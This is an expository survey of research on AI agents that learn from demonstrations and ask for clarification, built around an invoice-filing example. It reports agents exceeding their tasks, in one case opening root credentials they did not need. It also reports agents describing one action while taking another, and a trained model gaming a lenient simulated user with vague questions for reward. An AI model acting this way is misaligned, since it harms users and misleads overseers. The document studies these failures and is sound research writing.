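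Her answer may require more than one change to the agent's features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system in which a language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover a person's correction. If they don't, it adds a feature. It then widens features that are too narrow and removes irrelevant ones. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds a feature for the laptop, widens it to cover all electronics, and removes the feature for a bowl. In simulation, a system that could only add features scored the maximum of 1.00 when the task required only an added feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature needed widening. Widening is still a guess about what the person meant, so the invoice agent should test any widened feature on other invoices.

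### Reading the example properly

A good example doesn't help if the agent misreads it. Xing and colleagues found that their slide-editing agent did best with actions grouped under named subgoals, and that a badly organised record can do harm. In their example, the task is to make a title bold and set it to 36 point. The flat record lists seven clicks and keystrokes. The hierarchical record groups the same seven under three headings: select the title, make it bold and set the size.

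When asked to make a title and subtitle consistent, the agent succeeded in all three attempts without a demonstration, in none with the flat record and in two with the hierarchical one. The flat record ran the steps for the title and the subtitle together, and the agent confused them. The hierarchical record's benefit came from grouping the steps, since notes on what should be true before and after each stage added nothing measurable. Overall, though, the difference between the two formats was small enough to be chance. Grouping is still worth using because a program can do it without any work from the user.

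Grouping doesn't help when the agent copies the wrong details. In two of the precisely described tasks, the demonstration contained colours or coordinates that didn't suit the task. The agent succeeded every time without the demonstration and failed every time with it, whatever its format.

*Work2Skill* handles this with written instructions for the model that turns a recording into a skill. The model should keep whatever makes the procedure correct, including selection rules, formulas, thresholds, the order of steps and the final check. It should remove screen coordinates, timestamps and accidental clicks, and replace names, dates and amounts specific to the recording with values from the new task. A recorded change shows how the software works, but under these instructions it doesn't authorise the agent to make extra lasting changes.

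How well this works depends on the model that reads the recording. On 64 office and everyday tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 74.7 out of 100 without a skill and 85.3 with skills it had written from recordings. It scored only 75.8 with skills that a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had written from the same recordings.

The bookkeeper's one recording doesn't show whether "euros" is a rule or a detail. *Work2Skill* also doesn't run a skill before finishing it, and its final checks cover the file's structure, not whether the skill is right.

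### Trying the revised behaviour

The agent should therefore test its revised rule on other examples as well as the one that produced it. A rule that sends every 1,400-euro invoice from that one supplier to Review reproduces the recording but is useless for anything else. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) guards against this by trying each new robot skill on up to three other demonstrations in which the object is at least 5 cm away. It rejects a skill that explains none of them. One success is enough, so the bar is low, but the test stops a mere replay from passing as a skill. The invoice agent can test its rule on invoices that the bookkeeper filed last year.

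An agent can understand a demonstration correctly and still fail when it tries to copy it. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to pick up a spoon by the edge of its head. The person can do this easily, but the spoon may slip out of the robot's grip. Another demonstration of the same grip is unlikely to help, so the robot should ask to see a different grip.

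The person should see the trial as well. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, point out that teachers can judge what a robot has learned only from the behaviour they happen to see. In two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, feedback and guidance on their teaching made it roughly 169 to 180 per cent more efficient than unguided teaching.

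Without such feedback, people can badly misjudge what a learner has learned. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 papers, some of them about robots that learned nothing from their lessons. Scripted movements and a well-timed gaze were enough to make these robots seem to adapt, and people adjusted their teaching in response. An office agent could give the same impression by saying "Thanks, I've learned from that." It would be more useful to show the bookkeeper where the nine held invoices would go under the new rule.

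### Restating the rule

The agent can also tell her the rule it has inferred: "I'll send invoices without a purchase order number to Review, whatever the currency, amount or supplier. Is that right?" She can answer in seconds, and she may spot a mistake that last year's invoices don't reveal.

The most direct evidence comes from *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015), by Mayer, Soares and colleagues. Their tool learned to extract data from text files after the user highlighted a few examples. One version described the inferred program in English and let the user swap parts of it for alternatives. Another ran candidate programs on the user's file and asked about the first place where their results differed. In a study with 29 people, both versions significantly reduced errors without taking longer. People had slightly more confidence in the results when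 the tool asked questions. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) overstated these findings when it reported that the questions "vastly outperformed" the descriptions on speed and confidence.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of restating a rule, because the English version also offered alternatives and previewed their results. The descriptions could also be hard to follow. The correct program for extracting a list of authors, for example, took "everything between first whitespace and first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase". Few bookkeepers could confidently confirm that rule. Language models write more readable descriptions, but users can easily approve one that describes the wrong rule.

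*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found something similar when 248 people worked with an agent on everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. Letting people edit the agent's plan didn't make them better at judging whether to trust it, and the researchers suspect that plausible plans misled them. The agent used an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and people reviewed plans, not rules inferred from examples. Even so, the agent should probably add what its rule would change: "This would move the Marlow Print invoice out of Review."

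If she doesn't reply, the agent has no confirmation. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant's suggestion about audiobook narrators that the user never accepted. The assistant's memory stored the suggestion as a preference, and all four agents tested then bought an audiobook based on it without asking. The invoice agent should mark its rule as a proposal until she agrees.

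An agent may also state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. In *TellOnce* (2026), coding agents that received all of a user's earlier corrections as written rules complied with only 55.0 per cent of those that applied. Some repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it. Selecting the relevant rules and checking them while the agent worked raised compliance to 70.1 per cent. In a small study of eight people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that the most common agent error was describing one action and taking another. The agent therefore still needs a trial after the bookkeeper says "yes".

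### When to stop asking

An agent could stop asking once new examples no longer change its behaviour, but that may only mean that they all resemble the first one. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a robot should instead stop when it is confident that its remaining mistakes would be small. They measure these by

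regret = (best possible score − robot's score) / (best possible score − score of random behaviour)

The robot doesn't know the true reward function, so it samples many that fit the demonstrations and calculates its regret under each. It then estimates a limit that at least 95 per cent of possible regret values should fall below, with a margin for sampling error, and stops asking for demonstrations if that limit is under a chosen threshold.

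Suppose the invoice agent still gives currency a probability of 0.5, amount 0.3 and supplier 0.2, and plans to file all forty invoices by currency. It would misfile none if currency is the true rule, six if amount is, and three if supplier is. Random filing would misfile about 20, and dividing by that number gives a regret of 0, 0.3 or 0.15. The 95 per cent bound on regret is 0.3, because the amount rule has more than a 5 per cent chance of being true. That is above a threshold of 0.05, which allows one misfiled invoice, so the agent should keep asking. If the three rules agreed about all forty invoices, it could stop without knowing which was right.

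In simulation, the method was much more accurate than stopping when behaviour settled. On the simpler tasks, it needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than a robot that held back some demonstrations to test itself. Letting the robot request demonstrations where its possible regret was highest saved about another 13 per cent. When eleven people taught two simulated tasks, the method stopped after they had demonstrated 22 and 25 per cent of the possible situations, against 45 to 69 per cent with the other stopping rules. They rated its results at least as highly as those from the other rules. But that study used a threshold of 0.3, at which the invoice agent could misfile six invoices out of forty.

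The method tolerates some bad demonstrations. In simulation, it stopped too early less than 5 per cent of the time until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. But it assumes that the robot has the right features, so an agent that had never considered purchase order numbers could stop far too early. Reserving 10 per cent of the probability for an unlisted rule would prevent this, because the 95 per cent bound would then have to include that rule. If the agent still expects one slip in ten, the reserved probability falls below 5 per cent after its remaining rule has correctly predicted two new examples.

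## Training agents to request examples

Language-model agents often guess when they should ask, and their training is probably part of the reason. Developers train assistants on people's choices between possible replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that the people choosing see only the next reply. A complete answer that guesses the user's meaning looks better to them than a question, which hasn't helped the user yet. To learn to ask, an agent needs training that takes into account what happens after the question.

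### The training loop

For the invoice agent, a developer could write down a complete filing rule and hide part of it, such as the fact that only foreign invoices go to Review. The agent sees the rest and may ask questions. A simulated user, which is a program that knows the whole rule and is usually another language model, answers them. The agent then files a batch of invoices, and the developer's program scores the attempt:

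score = quality of the result − cost of asking

The agent attempts each task several times, and training makes the choices in attempts that score above average more likely. Nobody has to label questions as good or bad, because a useful question leads to better filing and so to a higher score.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this loop for image generation. They split a detailed description of a photograph into separate facts, hid up to 15 of them and had a model write a short request from the rest. The assistant, a small model (Qwen3-8B), questioned a simulated user and then wrote a full description. The assistant's score was the share of the hidden facts that its description contained.

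Training improved the assistant's questions but not its ability to guess. When allowed one question per hidden fact, it recovered 78.2 per cent of the facts, up from 27.7 per cent before training. When allowed no questions, it recovered 13.6 per cent, down from 14.8 per cent.

This score doesn't penalize asking and relies on the limit on the number of questions instead. That limit doesn't restrict length, and training made each question 22 to 37 words longer and each answer 7 to 10 words longer.

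The researchers also tried the assistant with 76 people, who each described six target images. With the trained assistant, people matched the images more closely, answered fewer questions and took less time than with the untrained one. The assistant kept asking until the person stopped it, so the study tested its choice of questions but not its judgement of when to stop.

### From navigation to conversation

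An earlier version of the loop did include a cost for each request. In Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, an agent has to find an object in a simulated house. It can ask an assistant to describe where it is, to describe the goal, or to give it an easier goal on the way. Each request and each move costs 0.01, and the agent also pays for its distance from the goal when it stops:

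total cost = 0.01 × (requests + moves) + remaining distance

In unfamiliar houses, the agent succeeded 3.0 per cent of the time on its own and 19.8 per cent when it could ask for help. A comparison agent that made about as many requests of each kind, but at largely random times, succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time. The trained agent had therefore learned something about when each kind of help was useful. Nguyen and colleagues chose not to train it to copy people's questions, because people rarely need to ask what objects are next to them, but a robot with poor vision might.

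Language models made it possible to train agents to ask free-form questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gave a simulated user a persona, such as a bistro owner, and a task, such as preparing for a job interview. GPT-4 saw the persona and wrote an ideal answer. The model being trained could not see the persona and held ten practice conversations with each simulated user. From each set of ten, the researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable and trained the model on it. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks.

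Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to factual questions with several possible meanings. They simulated one user for each meaning, had each user answer the model's clarifying question, and judged the question by whether the model then gave that user the right answer. Llama 3 trained this way scored 36.5 on F1, which measures how well the answers matched those the users wanted. It scored 30.9 when trained on ratings of single replies.

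Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this to longer tasks such as writing documents and code. Their method simulates the next few turns after a possible reply and scores the conversation by

task success − min(λ × words exchanged, 1) + a language model's rating of how interactive it was

where λ sets the price of the user's reading and writing. (The formula actually counts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. A reply that asks which tool to use completes nothing, so its immediate task score is zero, but it scores well once the simulation includes the program that follows. In a study with 201 people, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent.

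A conversation's score doesn't show which of its questions helped, so later methods try to credit each question separately. *IntentRL* (2026) does this for agents that question a user before starting long research tasks, rewarding each question for the value of the information it obtains.

### Rewarding questions for information gain

A paper from June 2026 calculates that credit directly. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a separate customer-service agent. Training goes as follows:

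1. The agent uses a tool, for example to look up an order, and sees the result.
2. The small model reads the conversation so far and either writes a question or decides that none is needed.
3. A simulated customer, who knows the full goal, answers the question.
4. The small model calculates how probable it finds the true goal with and without the question and answer.
5. The difference is the reward. The program compares several possible questions at the same point and makes the better ones more likely.

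The formula is

reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] / L

where L is the length of the goal in tokens. Unlike expected information gain, this reward uses one actual answer and the true goal, which the developer knows during training but the agent never will in use.

In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange black shoes for grey ones and pay with a gift card. If the model asks her to confirm that she still wants the grey shoes, she says yes, which adds nothing, and the reward is −0.05. If it asks how she wants to pay, she gives the gift card's number. The average log probability of the goal's tokens then rises from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. This means the model's typical probability for each token rises from 3.8 to 7.3 per cent. If the model asks nothing, the reward is zero.

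Deng and colleagues tested the result on 115 retail tasks like those in training and 50 airline tasks, which were new to the model. Qwen3-8B was the agent that carried out the tasks.

| Who asks the questions | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| The small model, untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
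| Trained on the goal's probability after the answer | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The clearest benefit is the fall from 4.2 questions to 1.3. Compared with asking nothing, success rose by about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks. There was little room for larger gains, because most of the agent's failures had causes other than not knowing the goal. The same agent averaged only 18.0 per cent when the customer stated the whole goal at the start.

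The poor result for training on the goal's probability after the answer is puzzling. The program compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, where the goal's probability beforehand is the same for all of them, so subtracting it can't change which question scores best. The difference in results may come from how the two versions score silence, or from luck in training.

The trained model also helped four other agents it hadn't trained with, including some much larger ones. Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7 percentage points over all five agents, but their figures for the individual agents average 3.4. The largest gain was with DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 33.3 to 39.7 per cent. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well with that agent, at 39.6 per cent, but asked 2.7 questions per task instead of 0.7.

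A good question can still come too late. One customer wanted a cabin upgrade and had a limit of 600 dollars, which could have applied to the upgrade alone or to the whole trip. The small model runs only after the agent has used a tool, so it generated a question about the limit after the agent had already bought the upgrade. For steps that can't be undone, such as paying an invoice, the small model would have to run before the tool does.

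### Learning a checklist

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and improve its instructions. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (July 2026), Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis derive a guideline for each type of task from examples with known answers. One model reads an incomplete request, the reference answer and a draft guideline, then writes a fuller request. A second model tries to complete the task from it alone. An optimisation program revises the guideline according to the results and repeats the process.

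The writer could give away the answer, so the program rejects requests that share too many six-character strings with the answer or contain phrases such as "the final answer is". Richter and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can miss leaks, though they found none when they read the guidelines.

On school maths problems that lacked a necessary fact, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was 1.1 per cent with the original requests, 8.9 per cent when the writer had no learned guideline, and 90.6 per cent when the writer had the guideline. But the writer could take the missing fact from the reference answer, which a user wouldn't have.

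A second test is closer to what the invoice agent has to do. The researchers gave the guideline to the model that had to complete the task, as a checklist of what it needed to know, and let it question a simulated user for up to ten turns. Performance rose by about 14 percentage points on the same kind of maths problem and 33 on incomplete programming tasks. These gains are still large, and a firm could get them without access to the model's weights.

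For an office agent, the main appeal is that the checklist comes from finished work. If last year's files recorded why each invoice went to Review, a learned guideline might include "check for a purchase order number", which was not on the invoice agent's own list.

### How the training can go wrong

#### Asking too much or too little

Wu and colleagues' model learned to ask more often, even when it did not need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3 per cent before training. But the share of clear questions that it answered directly fell from 90.4 to 72.3 per cent. The training score penalises length, but it also includes a rating for interactivity, which may have encouraged needless questions.

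Nguyen and colleagues' agent had a similar problem, even though each request carried a penalty. When they let it ask for easier steps towards an easier goal, its requests rose from 1.0 to 4.5 goals per attempt on tasks with unfamiliar objects, but it succeeded no more often. They attribute this to the agent overestimating how much those requests would help.

The other methods discourage needless questions in different ways. When a question and a direct answer tie, Zhang and colleagues count the answer as the winner. This trained their model to ask when a question would improve its answer, which is not the same as recognising ambiguity. The version based on Llama 2 matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7 per cent of the time, against 52.1 per cent for random choices. Andukuri and colleagues found that a model trained only on its questions lost the ability to answer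 and kept asking, so they also trained it on its final answers. Deng and colleagues' reward is higher for silence than for a useless question, but it includes no penalty for interrupting, so a barely useful question still scores higher than silence.

An agent can also stop asking too soon. Pranav M R and colleagues trained their assistant with a fixed number of questions, so it never practised deciding when to stop. When they let it decide, it usually asked fewer questions, and the share of hidden facts it recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training with simulated users who might lose patience didn't help. When tested with impatient users and a fixed number of questions, the assistant trained this way recovered 65.9 per cent of the hidden facts, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1 per cent.

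*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) points out that an information-gain reward provides no training signal if the agent never asks a question. Its method therefore adds a bonus for asking about requests labelled ambiguous. It gives no bonus for staying silent on a clear request. Because the bonus depends on the labels, they have to be accurate.

#### Asking what it could look up

Suppose the invoice agent asks the bookkeeper for a supplier's payment terms, which are in a file it can open. A simulated bookkeeper would answer at once. The answer would improve the agent's estimate of the goal, so an information-gain reward would be positive, even though the agent wasted the bookkeeper's time. The reward measures the improvement over doing nothing, but it should measure the improvement over opening the file.

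Deng and colleagues deal with this only by instructing the small model not to ask for data that a tool can retrieve. They also instruct it not to repeat questions, and the reward usually discourages repetition too, because a repeated answer adds nothing. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study complained that the assistant "asked me to repeat information I had already given it".

Most of the other methods can't teach an agent to search files before asking, because their tasks contain nothing to search. In the image task, for example, only the simulated user has the hidden facts.

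#### Learning to suit the simulated user

Deng and colleagues first trained with a cooperative simulated customer. When the model asked, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the customer revealed the next part of the goal. During training, the model soon learned to ask vague questions like this repeatedly, and it earned high rewards. These questions have the same fault as "please give me more examples".

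The researchers replaced the customer with a strict one who answers vague questions with "No, that's all" and gives details only when a question is specific and relevant. They used the strict customer only for training and tested with the original one. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user similarly dismisses any question that its background information can't answer.

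Strictness has a drawback for the invoice agent, though. "If the reason was something else, please tell me" is an open question, and it may be the only way to learn about purchase order numbers. A strict simulated bookkeeper might well reply "No, that's all", and the agent would learn to leave the question out. A better simulated user would dismiss an open question asked in place of a specific one, but answer an open question when the specific options don't fit.

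Changing the simulated user can also reduce the gains. Andukuri and colleagues found that their model won 72 per cent of comparisons when tested with the simulated user it had trained with, but at most 65 and 62 per cent with two others. They suggest training with several simulated users. Zhang and colleagues used different simulated users for training and testing so that the model could not succeed by learning the habits of one. Richter and colleagues instructed their simulated user to infer missing facts so that the problem could still be solved, which is unrealistic because a real user who didn't know something might say so.

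### Requests for demonstrations and test cases

Almost all of this work trains agents to ask verbal questions and use verbal answers. None of these methods trains an agent to request a demonstration, learn a general rule from it and apply the rule to later tasks. Their results are evidence that agents can learn to find out what is missing, but not that they can learn to choose a good example or ask for one clearly.

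Nguyen and colleagues come closest to training an agent to request examples. When their agent asks for an easier goal but is already next to the goal, the assistant tells it the best next move instead. This is like a one-step demonstration, but the agent uses the move at once and doesn't change how it acts in future. They also cite older research on "action advising", introduced by Torrey and Taylor in 2013, in which a learner decides when to ask a teacher for the right action. Some of these learners make that decision using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The teacher supplies actions in the learner's own terms, which a program can do easily but a bookkeeper would find harder.

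Programming assistants are another partial exception. A test case pairs an input with the output a program should produce, so it is an example of the wanted behaviour. Richter and colleagues' learned guideline for programming calls for one to three extra test cases that settle "tricky behavior", such as how to handle an empty list or a boundary value. These closely resemble the near misses that separate the invoice agent's rules. A bookkeeper could supply one by completing the sentence "An invoice for exactly 1,000 goes to …".

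An assistant that used this guideline as a checklist could ask for such test cases. But the paper's gain of 33 points comes from the whole checklist, which also covers function names, input types and error handling. That figure doesn't show how often the assistant asked for test cases or how much they helped.

### A training loop for examples

The following design is the writer's own and is untested. It keeps the loop, but the simulated user gives examples instead of verbal answers. These examples vary in quality, as people's do.

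The program picks a hidden filing rule and gives the agent one recorded example, forty invoices to file and a searchable archive of last year's work. The agent can search, file or send a request. The simulated bookkeeper may respond in several ways:

| What comes back | With the invoices | What the agent should learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| A useful example | She files the three invoices it asked about | Revise its rule and try it on other invoices |
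| A correct example that adds nothing | She files a 1,900-dollar invoice from a new supplier instead | Explain what was missing and ask again |
| A mistake | She puts the 400-euro invoice in the wrong folder | Notice the conflict and check before revising |
| Nothing | She is busy with payroll | File what it is sure of and hold the rest |

The probability of each response should depend on the request and be based on studies of real teachers. In Cakmak and Thomaz's study with cartoon faces, 17 of 80 people ruled out every wrong rule without guidance, and 41 of 80 did so with step-by-step guidance. These figures are a better starting point than assuming that everyone teaches perfectly, although cartoon faces differ from invoices.

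The score is the number of misfiled invoices that the request prevents, less the cost of the bookkeeper's time. With the probabilities used earlier for the three rules, filing all forty invoices by currency would misfile 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.4 of them on average. Suppose that three examples cost her as much trouble as 0.6 of a misfiled invoice, and that a reply which doesn't settle the rule teaches nothing. The expected scores are then

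- no request: 0
- "Please give me three more examples": (17/80) × 2.4 − 0.6 = −0.09
- a request that explains which examples to choose: (41/80) × 2.4 − 0.6 = 0.63

The agent would learn to make the clear request, and to make no request rather than a vague one. If the simulated bookkeeper always returned perfect examples, both requests would score 1.8 and the agent would have no reason to be clear. Any penalty for reading time would then train it to be vague.

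If the currency rule is right but the bookkeeper mistakenly puts the 400-euro invoice in the ordinary folder, the agent becomes less sure of that rule. An information-gain reward would then lower the score of a good request because of her mistake. The program should therefore send each request to several simulated bookkeepers and average the results. It should separately score how well the agent handles each reply, using invoices that were not part of the exchange.

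The archive lets the agent practice looking things up. If it can find a suitable example there, requesting one takes time without preventing any more mistakes. Some of the hidden rules should also depend on a feature that the agent hasn't listed, such as a purchase order number. The simulated bookkeeper should mention that feature if the agent asks whether there is another reason, so that the agent can learn that the question is worth including.

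## Testing whether an agent asks well

Developers who train an agent to ask for help need to know whether the training worked. The easiest thing to count is how often the agent asks. Three studies from 2026 counted this for clarifying questions in general, not for requests for examples.

### How often agents ask

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its context and run its tools. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared directory. One version gave complete instructions. The other six left the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or a constraint (such as which files are off limits) either ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every pairing of model and harness, for 20,160 runs in total.

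| Gap in the instructions | Runs in which the agent asked | Success | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

With complete instructions, agents succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time. Even when they had no goal, they asked in fewer than a third of runs. They asked least when a constraint was missing. They then finished 77.5 per cent of the tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but broke an unstated rule in every task they finished. The test is harsh because an agent can't ask about a ban it has no reason to suspect. But some agents had a hint. In one task, they opened a packet of root credentials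 they didn't need, which should make any agent hesitate.

Nobody replied to the agents' requests. For the last column, whenever an agent asked, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the average for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. This assumes the person gives a perfect answer and the agent makes full use of it, so the real gains would probably be smaller.

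In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on routine operations work, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. They wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 jobs, varying how clearly each stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five pairings of three models and three harnesses, and let the agents act without approval. In 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of runs, depending on the pairing, the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required.

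Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, which wasn't true of the other two gaps. Ji and colleagues explain that when the target is missing, the agent can ask a question that someone can easily answer, such as which of the five branches it sees should be deleted. When the intention is vague, it has less to ask about. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question rose from 30.2 per cent for the clearest statement of the action to 63.1 per cent at the third of four levels, then fell to 49.6 per cent for the vaguest. Greater danger leaves no fact missing, and the same agent asked about as often when a mistake would be serious (47.1 per cent) as when it wouldn't (42.0 per cent).

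Asking more was not enough to keep the agents safe. When they did act, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9 per cent of the time with a fully named target, but only 8.6 per cent with the vaguest target.

The explanation fits *AM-BENCH* less well, because there a missing goal prompted twice as many requests as missing context, which includes missing targets. Perhaps an agent can't begin without a goal but can still act on a vague order to delete something. Neither study found agents good at noticing the kind of gap the invoice agent faces. It has a goal, a target and a rule that works for the recorded invoice, so nothing stops it from filing all forty invoices.

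How often a model asks also depends on the harness. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5 per cent in another harness, OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run and no question. Ji and colleagues suspect the reason is that Codex offers the model an explicit tool for asking the user, but they did not test this by adding or removing one. Haiku's rate differed much less, at 44.5 per cent in Claude Code and 38.3 per cent in OpenCode.

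*AM-BENCH* reports a more extreme case, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions in the NullClaw harness and 3.0 per cent in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4 per cent) than in NullClaw (10.5 per cent). A figure for how often a model asks therefore means little unless the harness is named.

### Agents that assume or fail to notice

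An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed a gap in its instructions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, an October study, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in three deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They studied real searches by three junior researchers and found that first attempts often left out the scope of the question, the right technical term or what the researcher wanted from the answer. They then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. A language model sorted the agents' responses to these questions into those that asked, those that stated an assumption and carried on, and those that showed no sign of noticing. Its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 192.

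With all three kinds of detail removed, GPT-5.4 asked in 13 to 18 per cent of runs, depending on the benchmark. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in at most 2 per cent. In eight of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, the agent showed no sign in most runs of noticing that detail was missing. The reports' scores against the original question fell by 26 to 65 per cent, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. For example, when a question about bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote largely about people who cough up blood.

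Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of four conditions, scores fell further in runs with a stated assumption than in runs where the agent noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the worst gaps, which would lower those scores whatever the agent did next. DR Tulu doesn't support follow-up messages, so asking a question would have helped it little, and this may partly explain the low rates of asking.

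### What a count of questions leaves out

The invoice agent could send a request in every run and still ask for the wrong kind of help, or for an invoice that the bookkeeper can't find. It could also get a perfect answer and keep filing exactly as before. In each case, it would get a full score on a test that only counted questions. Huang and colleagues warn that a higher rate of asking is not the aim.

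There is good evidence that agents often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated people, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline, put 74 web tasks in their own words and often left out requirements. Nine models asked 609 questions between them, but only 24 per cent were about an omitted requirement. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the success it had lost.

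Tests that grade the wording would miss this. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a language model judged whether phone agents' questions were specific, were easy to answer and offered options. All the agents scored close to perfect, and the paper concludes that the problem is whether agents ask, not how they ask. But a well-worded question can be about something the user has already settled. A language model is also a poor judge of what a particular person can answer. In the robot game described earlier, novices failed at many fluently written requests.

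Scoring programs can also mark an agent down for doing what the user wanted. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, a user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped to let her do so, and the program marked the task as failed because no offer had gone out, although the simulated user gave the agent five out of five.

### Measures of a good request

The most important measure is how much the requested example improves the agent's work. It needs the right comparison. The person might have given a useful example anyway, so the gain should be

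gain = success after the requested example − success after an example the person chose unguided

Both figures should come from new cases. If the agent asks about a 300-pound invoice from Marlow Print and then files that invoice correctly, it has only followed an instruction. The test should also include invoices on which the agent's rival rules disagree. In the earlier batch of forty, an agent with the wrong rule might misfile only three, so a test that used only ordinary invoices could easily fail to show the difference between a good request and a bad one.

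*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) offers a partial test for agents that search for information. It measures the share of an agent's questions that were the right ones to ask, and the share that were both right and followed by progress on the task. If seven of ten questions are right but only four of those are followed by progress, the other three were wasted, either because the answers were poor or because the agent couldn't use them.

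Testing for unnecessary requests requires tasks where nothing is missing. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods which asked about vague instructions at similar rates could differ substantially once the test also included complete instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on F1, as Matsnev did, but counts individual questions and gaps instead of whole tasks. An agent that asks 50 questions to close three gaps, only three of them relevant, scores 0.11 out of 1. One that asks a single good question and misses the other two gaps scores 0.5. The simulated person in this benchmark answers only questions that match a prepared list and calls all others irrelevant, so a sensible request that the designers hadn't thought of would count as irrelevant too.

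Another way to discourage needless questions is to charge for them. *PACT* (2026), which deals with household and workplace robots that help people, uses

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

With the probabilities used earlier, filing all forty invoices by currency gets 37.6 right on average, for a utility of 0.94. Suppose instead the agent sends one message with three invoices attached, learns the rule from the reply, and files all forty correctly. If the message counts as one question, the utility is 40/41, or 0.98. If it counts as three, the utility is 40/43, or 0.93, which is worse than guessing. The formula also applies the same penalty whether the user can answer with a click or has to spend an afternoon reconciling accounts.

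Seconds of human effort are a better unit, counted from when the person opens the message until she sends her answer, including any time she spends looking for an invoice. Some studies count the words in the reply instead, but that leaves out the time spent searching. Time doesn't measure annoyance, so it makes sense to ask people about that too. In a study of customer-service agents discussed below, participants rated both the number of questions and the effort of answering them.

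Finally, a test should report the share of requests that people answered. The total has to include requests they ignored, declined or misunderstood. Otherwise an agent could look good by sending demanding requests that only the most motivated people complete.

### Simulated users as judges

Most of these tests, and most training, use a simulated user, which costs little and is always available. But a test needs a simulated user that responds to requests as a person would.

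People's answers are often much shorter than simulated users' answers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks. Short messages made up 29.0 per cent of the people's messages and 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's. In the robot search by Kwon and colleagues, simulated answers to open questions averaged more than 100 tokens, while most people typed three words or fewer.

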